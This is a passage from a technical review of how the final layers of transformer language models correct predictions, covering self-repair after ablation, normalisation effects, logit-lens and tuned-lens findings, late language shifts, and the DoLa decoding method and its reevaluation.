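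The researchers then took an attention layer that promoted the answer and replaced its output with what it produced on other prompts. The later MLPs still lowered the answer's logit, but by less. A fixed penalty on certain tokens would not have changed, so the MLPs' effect must depend on the attention layer's output. Copy suppression by L10H7 works similarly, but it requires the token to have appeared earlier in the text, and the answer to a factual prompt usually doesn't appear in the prompt.

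The measurements follow only the top token. If the late MLPs lower its logit and the runner-up's by the same amount, the odds between the two tokens don't change. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the MLPs recalibrate the prediction over a wider range of tokens.

### Why removing a component can understate what it did

Researchers often judge a component's importance by removing it and measuring how much the output changes. Negative feedback makes this unreliable. Suppose an attention head adds 1.0 to a token's logit, which causes a later MLP to subtract 0.7. If the head is removed, the MLP no longer subtracts 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Direct logit attribution gives the head a value of 1.0, because it measures only what the head wrote in the intact model. Both figures are correct, since removal also includes the change in the MLP's output.

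The gap between the two is called self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda define it for a single attention head as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the removal and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. In the example, self-repair is −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7. The name is somewhat misleading here, since no component has taken over the head's work. An MLP has merely stopped opposing it.

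Sometimes another component does take over. When McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 18 of the Chinchilla model, attention layer 20 raised its contribution to the answer, which they called the Hydra effect. For middle layers, later attention raised the answer's logit more and MLPs lowered it less, which together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The later layers' response tracked the removed layer's direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, with 92% of the variance explained, and almost all of that response came from the MLPs. The model was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suggested as the cause.

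McDougall and colleagues found that later heads in GPT-2 Small compensate in two ways when earlier heads are removed. They used sentences in which John and Mary go shopping and Mary then hands something to an unnamed person. The model completes these sentences with "John", and three heads in layer 9 copy the name. When the researchers removed those three heads, heads L10H7 and L11H10 suppressed the name less, which accounted for 39% of the later heads' compensation (self-repair). Backup heads also began copying the name. They normally attend less to a name that the layer 9 heads have already copied.

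### How much of the repair comes from normalisation?

Rushing and Nanda extended the measurement to ordinary text, removing one head at a time. Across a million tokens in Pythia-1B, they found self-repair in many late heads, including some in the last layer. When a last-layer head is removed, only the final normalisation can respond, because Pythia runs that layer's MLP in parallel with its attention heads.

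Removing a head usually shortens the residual vector, because the head's output partly points the same way as the rest. The normalisation then divides by a smaller number and enlarges every logit. If $S$ is that number before the removal and $S'$ after it, and no later component responds, the change in the correct token's logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

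A small change in scale can matter a lot because it multiplies the whole logit. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a token's centred logit of 15, and $S/S'$ is 1.02 when the head is removed. Rescaling adds 0.30 and losing the head's contribution subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21, and normalisation masks more than half of the head's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda found that this mechanism offset around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They used the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect and limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. Elsewhere they describe 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. They treat the number as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise estimate.

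The figure also overstates how much of the prediction is repaired. Suppose a rival token had a logit of 14 in the example. Rescaling raises it to 14.28, while the correct token ends up at 14.79. The correct token's lead falls from 1 to 0.51, a drop of 0.49, which is almost all of the 0.5 that the head supplied. If these were the only two plausible tokens, the correct one's probability would fall from 73% to 62%, with or without the rescaling. Rescaling pushes unlikely tokens further down, but it barely helps the correct token against a close competitor.

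How a head is removed matters for the same reason. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, replacing the output with zeros shortened the vector on every token tested, while replacing it with the head's output on unrelated text shortened it on 91% of them. Using zeros sometimes raised the correct token's logit even when the head had been contributing positively to it. Measuring the effect of later components alone therefore requires holding the normalisation scale fixed.

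### Single neurons behind the repair

The late MLPs contribute to self-repair through relatively few neurons at a time. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda removed an attention head in layer 30 and examined the 11,008 neurons of the last MLP. On more than 40% of the tokens where the head mattered most, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. In Pythia-160M, the neuron that compensated most had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and it lowered it less once the head was removed, as in the feedback example.

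Which neurons contribute most to the repair depends on the text. On the tokens where one Pythia-160M head was repaired most, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors more than 16% of the time. Rushing and Nanda suspect that some of these neurons are the suppression neurons described by Gurnee and colleagues, each of which responds to its own set of tokens. This would explain the variation, but they didn't check whether the neurons were the same.

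Self-repair is also erratic. For some heads, direct effect and loss after removal are almost unrelated across tokens, and sometimes the model does better without the head. Correcting measurements by adding back an average amount of self-repair, say 70%, would therefore be badly wrong for many individual predictions.

### Writing the answer onto token directions

The studies discussed so far explain how components lower tokens. To find what raises the winning token's logit, Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained nine models with the GPT-2 Small architecture and analysed the five that trained successfully. For each attention block and MLP, Oskin passed the output through the final normalisation and the unembedding, then measured the angle between the result and the model's final logits. An angle of 0° means that the component pushes every logit in the direction of the final prediction,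 and 90° means that overall it pushes neither toward that prediction nor away from it.

Attention's angle to the output stays between 75° and 96° at every depth. The MLPs' angle is also near 85° through most of the network, but it falls to about 55° over the last four layers. Direct logit attribution likewise shows that the last few MLPs supply almost all of the winning token's logit, with about a third coming from the final MLP alone. In the lens readings, the winning token moves into first place and stays there at layer 9.2 of 12 on average, and at 39% of positions this happens only at the last layer.

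Part of the reason may be that attention mixes information from several positions, each with its own next token. Oskin rotated the vectors that attention carries between positions by 10° toward the directions that the unembedding reads. This raised the loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When each position kept its own rotated vector, so that no mixing took place, the ratio was only 1.05. So the model seems to do better when attention moves information in directions that don't directly affect the logits. MLPs don't mix positions, but Oskin suggests that they also avoid the directions the unembedding reads until late, because they share a workspace with attention.

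Oskin finds that late MLPs raise the winning token, which seems to conflict with the result above that they often lower it in Chinchilla. The difference may come from the kind of text. On a factual prompt, attention can retrieve the answer, and the MLPs can then lower it. Both effects can also occur in one layer. In Rushing and Nanda's Pythia-160M experiment, the last MLP as a whole almost always raised the correct token, although the neuron that compensated most for a missing head was usually lowering it.

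Oskin's finding that attention adds almost nothing to the winning token is also compatible with copy suppression. When L10H7 lowers the logit of "love", it makes "war" more likely without adding anything to the logit of "war". An attribution that measures only contributions to the winning token's logit misses this effect.

### Added or rotated?

Oskin concludes that the model adds its prediction in token directions, which the unembedding reads, rather than assembling it elsewhere and rotating it into them. Oskin tested this by finding the single rotation that best maps the residual vectors at layer 8 to those at layer 11. It explained only 38% of the change, and the vectors also grew by a factor of 1.74, which no rotation can do. As a check, Oskin deliberately inserted a rotation, and the same method gave 100%. Oskin repeats the conclusion in the September 2026 paper.

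This is good evidence against a simple rotation, but it doesn't show that the last layers computed the answer. Suppose the last layers of the three-token model copy the third entry into the second and leave the third unchanged, so that (2, 0, 3) becomes (2, 3, 3). The layers have added to the vector and made it longer, but all the evidence for B was already in it, so this is still a change of encoding. A residual network makes every change by addition, whether it copies an answer or computes one.

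*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also reports that little of the residual stream reaches the output. On tightly constrained prompts, the part that the unembedding picks up had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, out of thousands. But such prompts allow few possible answers, so they may need fewer directions than ordinary text.

### Opposing contributions in newer models

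In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin separately added up the positive and negative contributions of all neurons and attention channels to the predicted token's logit in 18 models. Twelve of the models came from other developers and had up to 7 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen2.5, Gemma-3, Llama-3.2 and Mistral. At the median, the negative contributions totaled seven times the size of the net logit, so a net logit of 10 would mean contributions of +80 and −70.

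Opposition to the predicted token is thus common well beyond GPT-2. But the sum covers every layer, so it includes early contributions that later layers cancel. It also doesn't distinguish copy suppression or feedback from incidental effects. Oskin thinks most of the opposing contributions are a by-product of how the model keeps its residual stream organised.

Another test supports this reading for the top token. In Oskin's baseline model, keeping only eight components at a position and setting the rest to zero still produced the same token. In the twelve outside models, between two and sixteen components were enough. If late suppression had often decided which token came first, these small sets would have had to include the suppressing components. The test doesn't compare probabilities, though, so suppression could still strongly affect the top token's probability.

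## Do the corrections concentrate on a few tokens?

A final-layer correction combines the effects of every late component, from a head that lowers the logit of one repeated word to a normalisation step that rescales all the logits. The correction could mainly change the logits of a few tokens, or it could spread over the whole vocabulary. Its size could also depend on the next word in the text, with the last layers changing the logits more before a surname, for example, than before "the". These are separate questions, because a correction of any size can be concentrated or spread out.

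### Why nearly every logit moves

Both parts of the correction are the unembedding matrix $W$ times a vector, which has 1,600 entries in the largest GPT-2. A token's logit stays the same only if the vector is orthogonal to that token's row of $W$. Unless the rows line up in some special way, a nonzero vector of this size can be orthogonal to at most 1,599 of them, so more than 48,000 of the 50,257 logits must change. Most may change only slightly, so concentration is a matter of degree.

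There is also a limit on how sharply a correction can single out one token. Write $w_v$ for token $v$'s row. The largest share of the total squared change that any correction vector $x$ can give to that token is

$$\max_x \frac{(w_v\cdot x)^2}{\lVert Wx\rVert^2} = w_v^\top (W^\top W)^{-1} w_v$$

Over the whole vocabulary, these maximum shares add up to 1,600, the number of entries in the vector, so they average 1,600/50,257, or 3.2%. Tokens with unusual rows can have a higher maximum. For a token with the average maximum share, at least 96.8% of the squared change must fall on other tokens.

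### An effective number of tokens

One way to measure concentration is to compare squares with fourth powers. If $\delta_v$ is the centred change in token $v$'s logit, the effective number of tokens is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_v \delta_v^2\right)^2}{\sum_v \delta_v^4}$$

If $k$ tokens change by the same amount and the others don't change, the formula gives $k$. The table applies it to a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

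| Correction | Total squared change | Effective number of tokens | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower one token by 3 | 9 | About 1 | That token's odds fall to about 5% of what they were |
| Raise half the tokens by 0.1 and lower the other half by 0.1 | 500 | 50,000 | The odds between two tokens change by at most 22% |
| Lower one token by 3, as narrowly as 1,600 entries allow for an average token | 281 | About 930 | As for the single token, apart from small changes among the others |

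The bottom row shows the effect of the 3.2% limit. The other 49,999 logits each move by only about 0.07, but together they account for nearly all the squared change. The figure of 930 assumes these small changes follow a bell curve. So a correction with an effective number in the hundreds may still have one obvious target.

For centred changes, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the vocabulary size divided by the kurtosis, which researchers use to find prediction and suppression neurons. The neuron in the earlier example, which raises 350 of GPT-2's tokens equally and has a kurtosis of about 142, has an $N_{\text{eff}}$ of about 354. If the changes follow a bell curve, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is a third of the vocabulary size.

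### Large changes that hardly matter

Neither the total squared change nor the effective number shows how much the prediction changes. In the table, the broad correction has 56 times the squared change of the single-token correction, but its KL divergence can't exceed about 0.005 nats. Lowering one token's logit by 3 gives a KL divergence of 0.86 nats if the token's probability was 50%, and 0.000002 nats if it was one in a million.

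Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, explains the difference by writing both quantities as sums over pairs of tokens. With $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, the total squared change is

$$\sum_v \delta_v^2 = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v<w}(\delta_v-\delta_w)^2$$

and for small changes the KL divergence is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{v<w} p_v\,p_w\,(\delta_v-\delta_w)^2$$

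Every pair of tokens counts equally in the squared change, and most pairs include a token with almost no chance of coming next. In the KL divergence, each pair counts in proportion to the product of the two tokens' probabilities, so only pairs of plausible tokens matter much.

Xu tested how much the size of a logit change can differ from its effect on the prediction, using ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. Xu took the component of the final residual vector along the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least and replaced it with its average over other documents. This changed the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but the KL divergence and the change in loss were, on average, several times larger, because these directions carry a large share of the logit difference between the two leading tokens.

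The result varied a lot between documents. The total change in the prediction was larger than for random changes in only 47 to 68% of documents, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess loss. But the result held when Xu let the normalisation scale respond, and it means that a correction can be tiny when measured by squared change and still determine which token gets the highest logit.

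A better count would therefore weight each token by its probability, for example by replacing $\delta_v^2$ in the formula with $p_v(\delta_v-\bar\delta)^2$, where $\bar\delta$ is the probability-weighted average change. If the last layers changed the balance between two equally likely tokens and also shifted the logits of thousands of implausible ones, this count would be about 2.

### What researchers have measured

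No published study appears to have computed an effective number of tokens for the last layers' correction, with or without such weights. The nearest precedent is in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a residual vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called latents. The paper removes one latent at a time at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and records the resulting logit changes at that position and later ones, covering 16 positions in all. After subtracting the median change at each position, it computes

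$$\frac{\left(\sum |\delta|\right)^2}{\sum \delta^2}$$

and calls the result the effective number of vocabulary tokens affected. This measures what a feature at layer 8 does through all the later layers, which is different from what the last layers add. The formula also gives much more weight to small changes. For the correction in the bottom row of the table, it gives about 31,000 tokens instead of 930, so a claim that a correction "affects" some number of tokens means little without the formula.

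In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) used the weights of single neurons to track the kurtosis of their effects on the vocabulary while OLMo-2 7B, an open model, was training. Kurtosis rose sharply early in training and became concentrated in the middle and final layers. Neurons in this model's late layers are therefore more selective about which tokens they affect than neurons in its early layers.

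But a sum of selective neurons needn't be selective. Suppose 100 neurons contribute equally, each has a kurtosis of 142, and their patterns are independent. The kurtosis of their sum is only about 4.4, which gives an effective number of about 11,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. Even one neuron can combine several sets of tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues developed a method for splitting a neuron's weights into such sets, and in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B they could remove one set's effect while largely preserving the others.

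Late corrections are therefore probably broad when every token counts equally. Whether they are also broad among the plausible tokens remains unmeasured.

### Early predictions and common words

There is much more evidence on which kinds of next token the layers change. Gupta and colleagues used tuned lenses to follow the top prediction through the layers of GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B as the models continued Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. They divided each model's vocabulary into four groups by how often the tokens occur in Wikipedia.

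| Tokens, ranked by frequency | Share of the text |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 23–25% |
| 11–100 | 16–20% |
| 101–1,000 | 16–21% |
| All the rest | 35–40% |

After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the lens's top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Tokens outside the most common thousand made up about 10% of early predictions, and their share roughly quadrupled by the output. The trend was similar in the other three models.

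Gupta and colleagues also measured a flip rate, the percentage of a layer's top predictions that differ from the model's final choice. In Pythia, about 80% of the first layer's top predictions later changed when the predicted token was among the ten most common, and nearly all changed when it was outside the thousand most common. The flip rate fell with depth. They conclude that early layers make statistical guesses, which later layers refine using the context.

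Some information about the context must already be readable after the first layer, because 20% of the common-word guesses there survive to the output. A lens that always predicted "the" would probably match the output much less often, since "the" makes up only 4 to 5% of the text. The flip rates are weaker evidence about final-layer corrections, because any later layer can overturn a first-layer guess.

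### Does the model guess, or does the lens?

A tuned lens trained on vectors with little useful information should predict common words, since that minimises its loss. The early guesses may therefore come from the lens's training. Gupta and colleagues offer several arguments against this, but none is conclusive.

They argue that common words dominate only in the early layers, whereas a bias from training would appear at every layer, because every translator has the same training objective. But training pushes a lens toward common words most when its input contains the least information about the next token, so a training bias would produce the same pattern.

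They also checked the lens for bias by comparing its average probabilities with the model's. The two matched closely in Pythia 6.9B, so the lens doesn't give common words too much probability overall. But a lens that ignores its input can pass this kind of test, even though it would rank the same very common token first at every position.

In the strongest control, Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the loss reduced by a factor of 1,000, which gave it about as much influence as a much rarer token. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers, so the lens probably did not learn "the" simply because that one token dominated the loss. But the other very common tokens kept their full influence, and training on them could still have led the translator to push the vector in a direction that favours common words in general, including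 "the". Reducing the influence of all the common tokens together would test this.

The plain logit lens shows the opposite pattern. Its early top predictions come mostly from outside the thousand most common tokens, and it gives common tokens too little probability. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to its failure to decode early layers, and the earlier evidence of bias in the logit lens supports this explanation. The two lenses differ only in the translator, so the contrast still shows the translator's effect. In the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the translator's constant accounted for nearly all of that effect. If the same holds for these four models, the early preference for common words mostly reflects what later layers add on average, or a fixed difference in encoding. Running the lens with only the translator's constant would show how many of the early guesses depend on the vector.

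### Function words and content words

Gupta and colleagues next grouped the models' final predictions by part of speech, using 100,000 passages for each category and model. For each predicted token, they found the earliest layer at which the tuned lens ranked that token first. In both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, this was about layer 5 of 32 on average for determiners such as "the", and about layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. At layer 10, the lens's top token matched the final one about twice as often when the final token was a function word or punctuation mark as when it was a content word.

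Part of this gap follows from the early preference for common words. If a lens predicts "the" almost everywhere in the early layers, it will be right early wherever the model eventually predicts "the". The researchers also recorded the last time a token reached first place, to exclude brief early appearances, and found the same order. But this doesn't remove the problem, because a default guess that turns out to be right may never lose first place. The probability of "the" could rise from 6% to 90% over the later layers without any change in its rank, so a measure of rank would miss this large change in the prediction.

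The order also appears with the plain lens, which has no such default. In *LayerLens*, Rathi (2026) tracked the rank of the correct next token in Qwen3-0.6B, a small 28-layer model, on 2,500 sentences of news, science, stories, social media posts and code. Rathi counted a token as settled when its rank stayed the same for five layers in a row, and assigned it the final layer if that never happened. On average, conjunctions settled at layer 21.9 and proper nouns at layer 27.9. Determiners and prepositions settled in between, before nouns and verbs. The order was broadly the same in the four kinds of ordinary text, and GPT-2 showed a similar pattern.

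These averages combine words the model settles on late with words it never predicts correctly. A token at rank 3,000 will almost never keep exactly that rank for five layers, so most words that the model fails to predict are assigned the final layer by default. In Rathi's data, the correct token never ranked first for 81% of verbs, compared with 33% of determiners. The average of 27.9 out of 28 for proper nouns therefore probably means that nearly all of them never settled, and we can learn little from it about when the model worked out the ones it got right.

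Rathi reports that when the correct token climbed sharply in the last quarter of the layers, the model's final prediction was still wrong 86% of the time, even with synonyms counted as correct. The correct token's final probability averaged only 3.5%. In this model, a late rise often takes the correct token from very unlikely to somewhat less unlikely.

### Facts and answer options

Names often take several tokens, and the later ones are easier to predict after the first. Gupta and colleagues examined this with factual prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", using only answers the model got right. The table gives the approximate average layer at which the tuned lens first ranked the right token highest.

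| Token of the answer | Pythia 6.9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only token of a one-token answer | 15 | 20 |
| First token of a longer answer | 25 | 25 |

For three-token answers in Pythia, the average layer was about 27 for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third. Both models have 32 layers, so the first token of a long name is among the latest predictions in the study. The researchers suggest that a model has to anticipate the rest of the name before it can produce the first token.

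That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. Facts with long names as answers may simply be rarer than facts with one-token answers. When the researchers repeated the analysis on wrong answers, using another language model to judge which outputs were attempts at a fact, the first tokens of long answers no longer took more layers than one-token answers. There is also a simpler explanation for why "City" arrives early after "New York". The current token is "York", and the translator may supply "City" itself, as with "States" after "United".

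Multiple-choice questions show a different pattern. When the prompt included four worked examples, the valid options, such as A to D, moved into the top ranks during the first half of the network, and later layers changed their order. In a test of whether a text is positive or negative, Pythia's readings favoured "positive" on average until the last layer. In that test, a correction may only need to change the balance between two tokens that already rank highest.

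Gupta and colleagues supported this account with activation patching, which doesn't depend on the lens. They copied a vector from a sentiment question into the same layer during a question with lettered options. When they did this in Pythia's early layers, the model still answered with a letter, but after a certain layer it answered "positive" or "negative". The type of answer is therefore fixed at the last position by that depth, although the test doesn't show when the model chooses between the options. The lens predicted the depth of this switch well in three of the models but not in Llama 3 8B.

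### Late changes of language

The last layers sometimes appear to replace a word with its translation. In 2024, Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 2 models, which were trained mostly on English text. When the output was in another language, they found English versions of the answer in the middle layers. They interpreted this as evidence that the models represent meaning in a latent language before producing the output.

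Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, repeated this kind of test on newer models. They gave models words to translate and added up the lens's probabilities for all tokens that could begin the answer in each language. In Llama-2-7B, English answers kept a relatively high probability across the layers even when English was neither the source nor the target language. The effect was weaker in Aya-23-8B and weaker still in Apertus-8B, which are more multilingual, and in Apertus the target language also became dominant at an earlier layer. A late shift away from English is therefore not a general property of transformers and probably depends on the training data.

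The apparent timing also depends on the method. For open-ended questions in many languages, Bayazit and colleagues compared the logit lens with the tuned lens and a third method that doesn't use the vocabulary. The third method finds the language whose typical vectors at a given layer are most similar to the vector being examined. Between 50 and 75% of the way through the network, the logit lens gave much more weight to English, while the other two methods favoured the language of the question.

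The tuned lens may favour that language early because it is trained to match the output. The comparison of vectors involves no such training, so it is better evidence that information about the language is present before the logit lens can detect it. But these questions were written in the language of the answer, so the vectors may resemble, say, Turkish vectors because the model has just read Turkish rather than because it is about to write it.

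*Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) also finds a shift toward the target language near the final layers, using the logit lens on Qwen2.5, Gemma3 and the Japanese model LLM-jp-3. The paper suggests that this late shift explains why a consistent internal language isn't always necessary for good performance. The evidence for that explanation is thin because Qwen2.5 and Gemma3 performed poorly on the questions about culture and geography, answering at most about 2% correctly in Japanese or Chinese.

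Interventions give firmer evidence. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) replaces a model's MLPs with a trained approximation made of many features, each active on only some inputs. Features specific to one language appeared mainly in the early and late layers. Switching off one language's late features and adding another's, taken from translated prompts, substantially raised the rank of the token in the new language. Late layers can therefore control the output language, but the experiment doesn't show that information about that language was absent from earlier layers.

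A change of language also shows that a correction's breadth depends on whether one counts the logits it changes or its effect on the top prediction. A feature that favours French may raise the logits of thousands of French tokens and lower those of thousands of English ones. If the model already represents the next word's concept as a flower, the top prediction may change only from "flower" to "fleur".

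### Generating text from the change between layers

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) bases a method of generating text on the idea that predictions of factual words change in the late layers. The paper first compares LLaMA-7B's logit-lens readings with the model's final output using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that averages each distribution's KL divergence from the mean of the two.

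In the main example, the model answers a question about the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize. The readings for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" stayed far from the output even in the higher layers, while those for "was", "the", "to" and "in" were close to it from the middle layers on. Unlike the rank of the top token, this measure covers the whole distribution, so a function word can't look settled just because the model's default guess was correct.

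The tokens that settled late were ones the model had to supply from memory. "Nobel Prize" is a name, but it settled early because the model could copy it from the question. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the higher layers inject this knowledge, but the same divergences would appear if the model already had the answer and only converted it into a readable form in those layers.

At each step, DoLa picks the earlier layer $M$ whose reading is furthest from the output, within a range of candidate layers. It then scores each token $v$ by how much its probability has grown since that layer:

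$$\text{score}(v) = \log\frac{q_N(v)}{q_M(v)} \quad\text{if}\quad q_N(v) \ge 0.1\,\max_w q_N(w)$$

Here $q_N$ is the model's output distribution and $q_M$ is the logit-lens reading at layer $M$. Tokens below the cutoff can't be chosen, and a softmax turns the remaining tokens' scores into probabilities.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Washington State, with these invented probabilities: "Seattle" goes from 40% at the earlier layer to 45% at the output, and "Olympia" goes from 5% to 40%. Their ratios are 1.125 and 8, so DoLa gives "Olympia" 88%, although "Seattle" has the higher probability at the output. If an irrelevant token grew from 0.001% to 2%, its ratio would be 2,000, far higher than either city's, but DoLa would exclude it because its output probability is below the cutoff of 4.5%.

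The score is the output logit minus the lens logit, up to a constant shared by all tokens. DoLa therefore ranks plausible tokens by the correction measured from layer $M$. Any fixed error in the lens also enters the score. For LLaMA-7B, the candidate layers were in the upper half of the network on TruthfulQA and in the lower half on most other tests. The method therefore depends mostly on changes over many layers, and we can learn little from it about the last one or two.

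### DoLa's gains and a later test

The table gives some of Chuang and colleagues' results without and with DoLa. On TruthfulQA, single-answer accuracy is how often the model ranks the one true option highest. The probability on true answers is the combined share that the true options receive.

| Model | Single-answer accuracy | Probability on true answers | Written answers both true and informative | GSM8K (maths) |
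|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.6%, 32.2% | 40.6%, 63.8% | 26.9%, 40.8% | 10.8%, 10.5% |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.3%, 28.9% | 43.3%, 64.9% | 32.4%, 44.6% | 16.7%, 18.0% |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7%, 30.5% | 49.5%, 62.3% | 31.7%, 49.1% | 33.8%, 35.5% |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8%, 31.1% | 46.9%, 64.6% | 34.8%, 49.2% | 51.2%, 54.0% |

Single-answer accuracy improved clearly only in the smallest model. The gains on written answers look more consistent, but they don't always come from more true answers. With DoLa, LLaMA-33B's share of true answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. Its combined score still rose because "I have no comment" replies, which count as true but uninformative, fell from 38% to 8%.

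The large gains in the middle column also depend partly on a scoring error identified by Da Silva and colleagues. The original evaluation summed DoLa's raw scores over each answer's tokens as if they were log-probabilities. But raw scores can be positive, so a long answer can score higher simply because it has more tokens. When Da Silva and colleagues applied the softmax first, the probability LLaMA-7B gave to true answers still rose substantially, from 41% to 52%, but not to 64% as in the original evaluation.

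DoLa's improvement mostly failed to carry over to newer models. The same measure rose from 43% to 44% for Llama 2 7B, didn't change for Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B or OLMo 7B, and fell from 63% to 46% for Qwen 2 72B. Pythia 6.9B was the exception, rising from 37% to 52%, but its accuracy on a test of completing news passages fell from 51% to 48%. Changing the candidate layers and the cutoff made little difference to this pattern across ten models. These figures use the settings that gave the best single-answer accuracy, so they favor DoLa on that measure.

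The failure counts against the idea that a late change marks a token as true, but it is consistent with the observation that names and dates change late. A score based on growth can't separate true and false answers that rise at the same layer, as they did in the lens readings of Da Silva and colleagues. The later layers may raise both the correct year and a wrong one because both are years.
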